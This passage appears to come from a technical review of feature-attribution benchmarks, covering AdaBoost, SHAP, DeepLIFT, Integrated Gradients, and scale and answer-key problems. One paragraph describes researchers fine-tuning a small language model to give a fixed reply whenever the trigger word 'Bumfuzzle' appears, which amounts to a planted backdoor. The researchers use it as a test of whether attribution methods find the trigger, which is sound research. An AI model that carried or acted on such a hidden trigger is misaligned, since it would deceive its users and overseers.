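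AdaBoost, which by default combines many decision trees that each make a single split, failed the first test only on the three XOR datasets with a total of 1, where its scores added up to 0. No single split on an XOR coin reduces the uncertainty about the target. The zeros are correct for this model, which can't learn XOR, but wrong for the data.

The version that came closest to passing the first test was a type of support vector machine, which failed on just two datasets. Both contained only useless features, and it gave each feature a score of 0.5, so the scores of three features added up to 1.5.

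Mutual information and two other measures passed the selector test but gave both XOR coins a score of zero, because they score each feature alone. Only the BP score and one random forest passed the selector test, the XOR test and the test with a sole informative feature. The forest's result fits the theorem that idealized random forests compute Shapley values of mutual information.

The ranking failures depend partly on which relationships a method can detect. In two of the datasets, the target is a number from 0 to 7, and two columns contain its square and its cube. Each column determines the target, but the linear correlation with the target is 0.96 for the square and 0.91 for the cube. Ordinary correlation therefore ranks the square above the cube and fails the test.

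### How much of this is a matter of scale

Many versions failed because their scores aren't on a scale from 0 to 1. Mutual information could pass the selector test only because the software measured it in bits. A feature that determines a fair coin flip has 1 bit of mutual information, which is only 0.69 nats, the other common unit. When one feature determined the target and two were noise, 360 versions failed to give the determining feature the required score of 1, while only 89 gave the wrong score to one noise feature and 88 to the other.

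The fixed tolerance is also stricter for methods with large scores. Pries and colleagues report two runs of a random forest on the same dataset, with scores that add up to 94.6 and 93.5. The difference between the sums is about 1%, but it is 110 times the tolerance, so this method could fail the stable-sum test even if nobody added a feature.

Scale doesn't explain the BP score's lead, however. Multiplying the score by 100 would make it fail six tests but still pass 12, one more than the best of the other methods. The more serious problem is that Pries and colleagues chose the tests from properties they had already proved for their own score.

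One of these tests is specific to the BP dependency and requires each feature's score to be at least that feature's BP dependency divided by the number of features. The Shapley value of mutual information divided by entropy also satisfies all three axioms, but it would fail this test. In one dataset, where a feature sorts the target's 1,000 values into ten bins, the test requires that feature to score at least 0.30, but its Shapley value is about 0.11.

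Counting passed tests can also rank a useless method highly. The 20 best versions include one called "null", which passed ten tests and failed eight. In caret, the R package that supplied the underlying model, "null" is a model that ignores every feature. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would also pass ten tests and fail eight. It would never give credit to noise, its scores would always have the same sum, and it would never rank one feature above another. Pries and colleagues caution that the tests differ in difficulty and that they weren't trying to produce a fair ranking.

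### What survives these objections

The 468 versions aren't independent evidence. Permutation importance, for example, appears with almost 20 prediction models, so one weakness can count many times. Many of the methods also aim to describe a trained model rather than the data. In the three datasets with bins, the target has a different value in every row, so the feature that has to rank first is effectively a row number.

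The experiment leaves out regression because the results would depend on how the analyst binned continuous values. It also can't show that a method satisfies an axiom in general. Sarpong and Commey point out that showing a method satisfies completeness requires a mathematical proof, which results on a dataset can't provide.

The failures that don't depend on scale are more informative. A score of zero means the same in any unit, so methods that gave both XOR coins zero missed all the information in the pair. Changing units also can't fix a ranking that puts a partly informative feature above one that determines the target. The 184 failures on null-independent features are fairly strong evidence against the versions that failed, because the datasets contain no chance patterns. Some methods create such patterns by resampling rows, but the scores they give an analyst still credit noise.

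The unstable sums are harder to judge because of the tolerance. The sum rose at least once for 279 versions and fell at least once for 232. Most of these errors occurred when Pries and colleagues added a fully informative column to the binary digits, which already determined the target. Adding a copy of a perfect predictor also changes the sum of leave-one-out scores and the sum of the features' individual values.

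Reordering the columns also changed the scores of 288 versions by more than the tolerance. Randomness explains some of this, but probably not all. In the selector datasets, versions failed less often when $p$ was below 1/2 than in the mirror-image dataset, which differs only in the order of its rows and columns.

### Neural networks with known answers

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand so that they knew how each network used its inputs. They tested seven methods for explaining single predictions, using 1,000 inputs per test and five versions of each network.

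One test checks a property close to null-independence. Some features raise the network's score for every class by the same amount, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities and should get zero. Six methods had an error of 0. The seventh, DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity at a baseline, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library that applied one of DeepLIFT's steps at the wrong point. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to 0. Captum users could therefore have seen DeepLIFT give credit to irrelevant features, which the method as designed does not do.

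Another of their tests has a questionable answer key. In this test, a switch changes the weight on a number. Suppose the weight is 1 when the switch is off and 3 when it is on. The input is the number 2 with the switch on, so the output is 6. The baseline is the number 0 with the switch off. The answer key gives 6 to the number and 0 to the switch, which are the gains when the switch is changed from its baseline first. The Shapley value averages the gains over both orders and gives 4 to the number and 2 to the switch. Both answers satisfy sum-to-total, but the key gives zero to a switch that triples the output. The benchmark still records an error for Shapley values and none for Integrated Gradients.

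In a third test, one feature cancels another, so the output equals the baseline output and the scores should add up to zero. In the handmade networks, Integrated Gradients gave both features a score of zero. The sum was correct, but the scores did not show the two offsetting effects.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to give one fixed reply whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". This word alone determines the reply, so it should get nearly all the credit. In a version of the model that they trained especially hard to respond to the word, the word's approximate share of the credit was 1.00 with leave-one-out, 0.67 with sampled Shapley values and only 0.04 with Integrated Gradients. In a version that kept more of its general ability, no method gave the word more than 0.08. Leave-one-out suits this task well because no other word in the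 prompt can replace the trigger.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a much smaller example in which SHAP itself is the problem, not the software. The model has two binary features and these outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

For the input $(1, 1)$, the first feature guarantees an output of 1, so changing the second has no effect. Yet SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second 1/4. The average output is 3/4, so the scores correctly sum to the difference between the output and the average. The second feature isn't null-independent under SHAP's value function, because learning it first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. SHAP's scores therefore satisfy the axioms here, even though they give all the credit to a feature that can't change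 the prediction.

### Irrelevant features in simulated data

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 datasets of 1,000 rows each. In half of them, the target was the exclusive-or of two features, and in the rest it depended only on the first. They varied the correlation between the features and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the target's labels.

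With no correlation and no flipped labels, a random forest predicted the one-feature target perfectly but still gave the unused feature a score of 0.16. In a single decision tree, the feature's built-in score was zero. A likely reason for the forest's nonzero score is that standard software rescales each tree's scores to add up to 1 before averaging them. The trees had at most two levels of splits, so some would have split only on the unused feature, giving it a score of 1 in those trees.

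When half the labels are flipped, the target is pure noise, so the correct total is zero. The tree and forest scores still added up to 1 in all eight of these datasets, and in one, a decision tree assigned the entire total to the unused feature. Pries and colleagues found the same false totals.

The answer key that Ayad and colleagues use also has problems. For the one-feature target, it gives the used feature a score of 1 and the unused feature a score equal to its correlation with the used one, so the scores it treats as correct can add up to as much as 2. For noisy data, it multiplies the scores by the fraction of flipped labels. It therefore gives each XOR feature 0.125 when 25% of the labels are flipped and 0.25 when 50% are flipped, although at 50% the features carry no information about the labels. The measured scores are therefore more useful than the comparisons with the key.

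Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested 12 global scores on ten correlated features, $X_0$ to $X_9$, with 5,000 rows and at least 50 repetitions. The target was $X_0 + 2X_1 - X_4^2 + X_7X_8$, which leaves five features unused. In the comparison they highlight, only three scores gave credit to an unused feature: SAGE with conditional averages and two versions of a feature's value alone. This doesn't violate null-independence. For example, $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$ and explains about 23% of the target's variance by itself. The experiment therefore tests the minimal axiom rather than null-independence, as do parts of the simulations by Raskutti and colleagues.

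### Few later tests check the sum

Most later benchmarks can't test sum-to-total because they rescale the scores or compare only rankings. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rescale the scores, as do Ayad and colleagues and *xplainfi*, which compares five methods across software packages over 25 repetitions. *xplainfi* found that most packages agreed closely on permutation importance, but one gave different scores with the same ranking, probably because it measured error differently. *Ψ-Resilience* (2026) reports only the rank correlation between each method's scores and the true ones, which was between 0.69 and 0.81 for permutation importance.

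*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) measures the completeness residual (the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output) for neural networks that process graph data. The usual approximations of Integrated Gradients left a visible gap when they used only a few points. An exact method designed for networks built from polynomials reduced the gap to the limit of the computer's precision with eight points.
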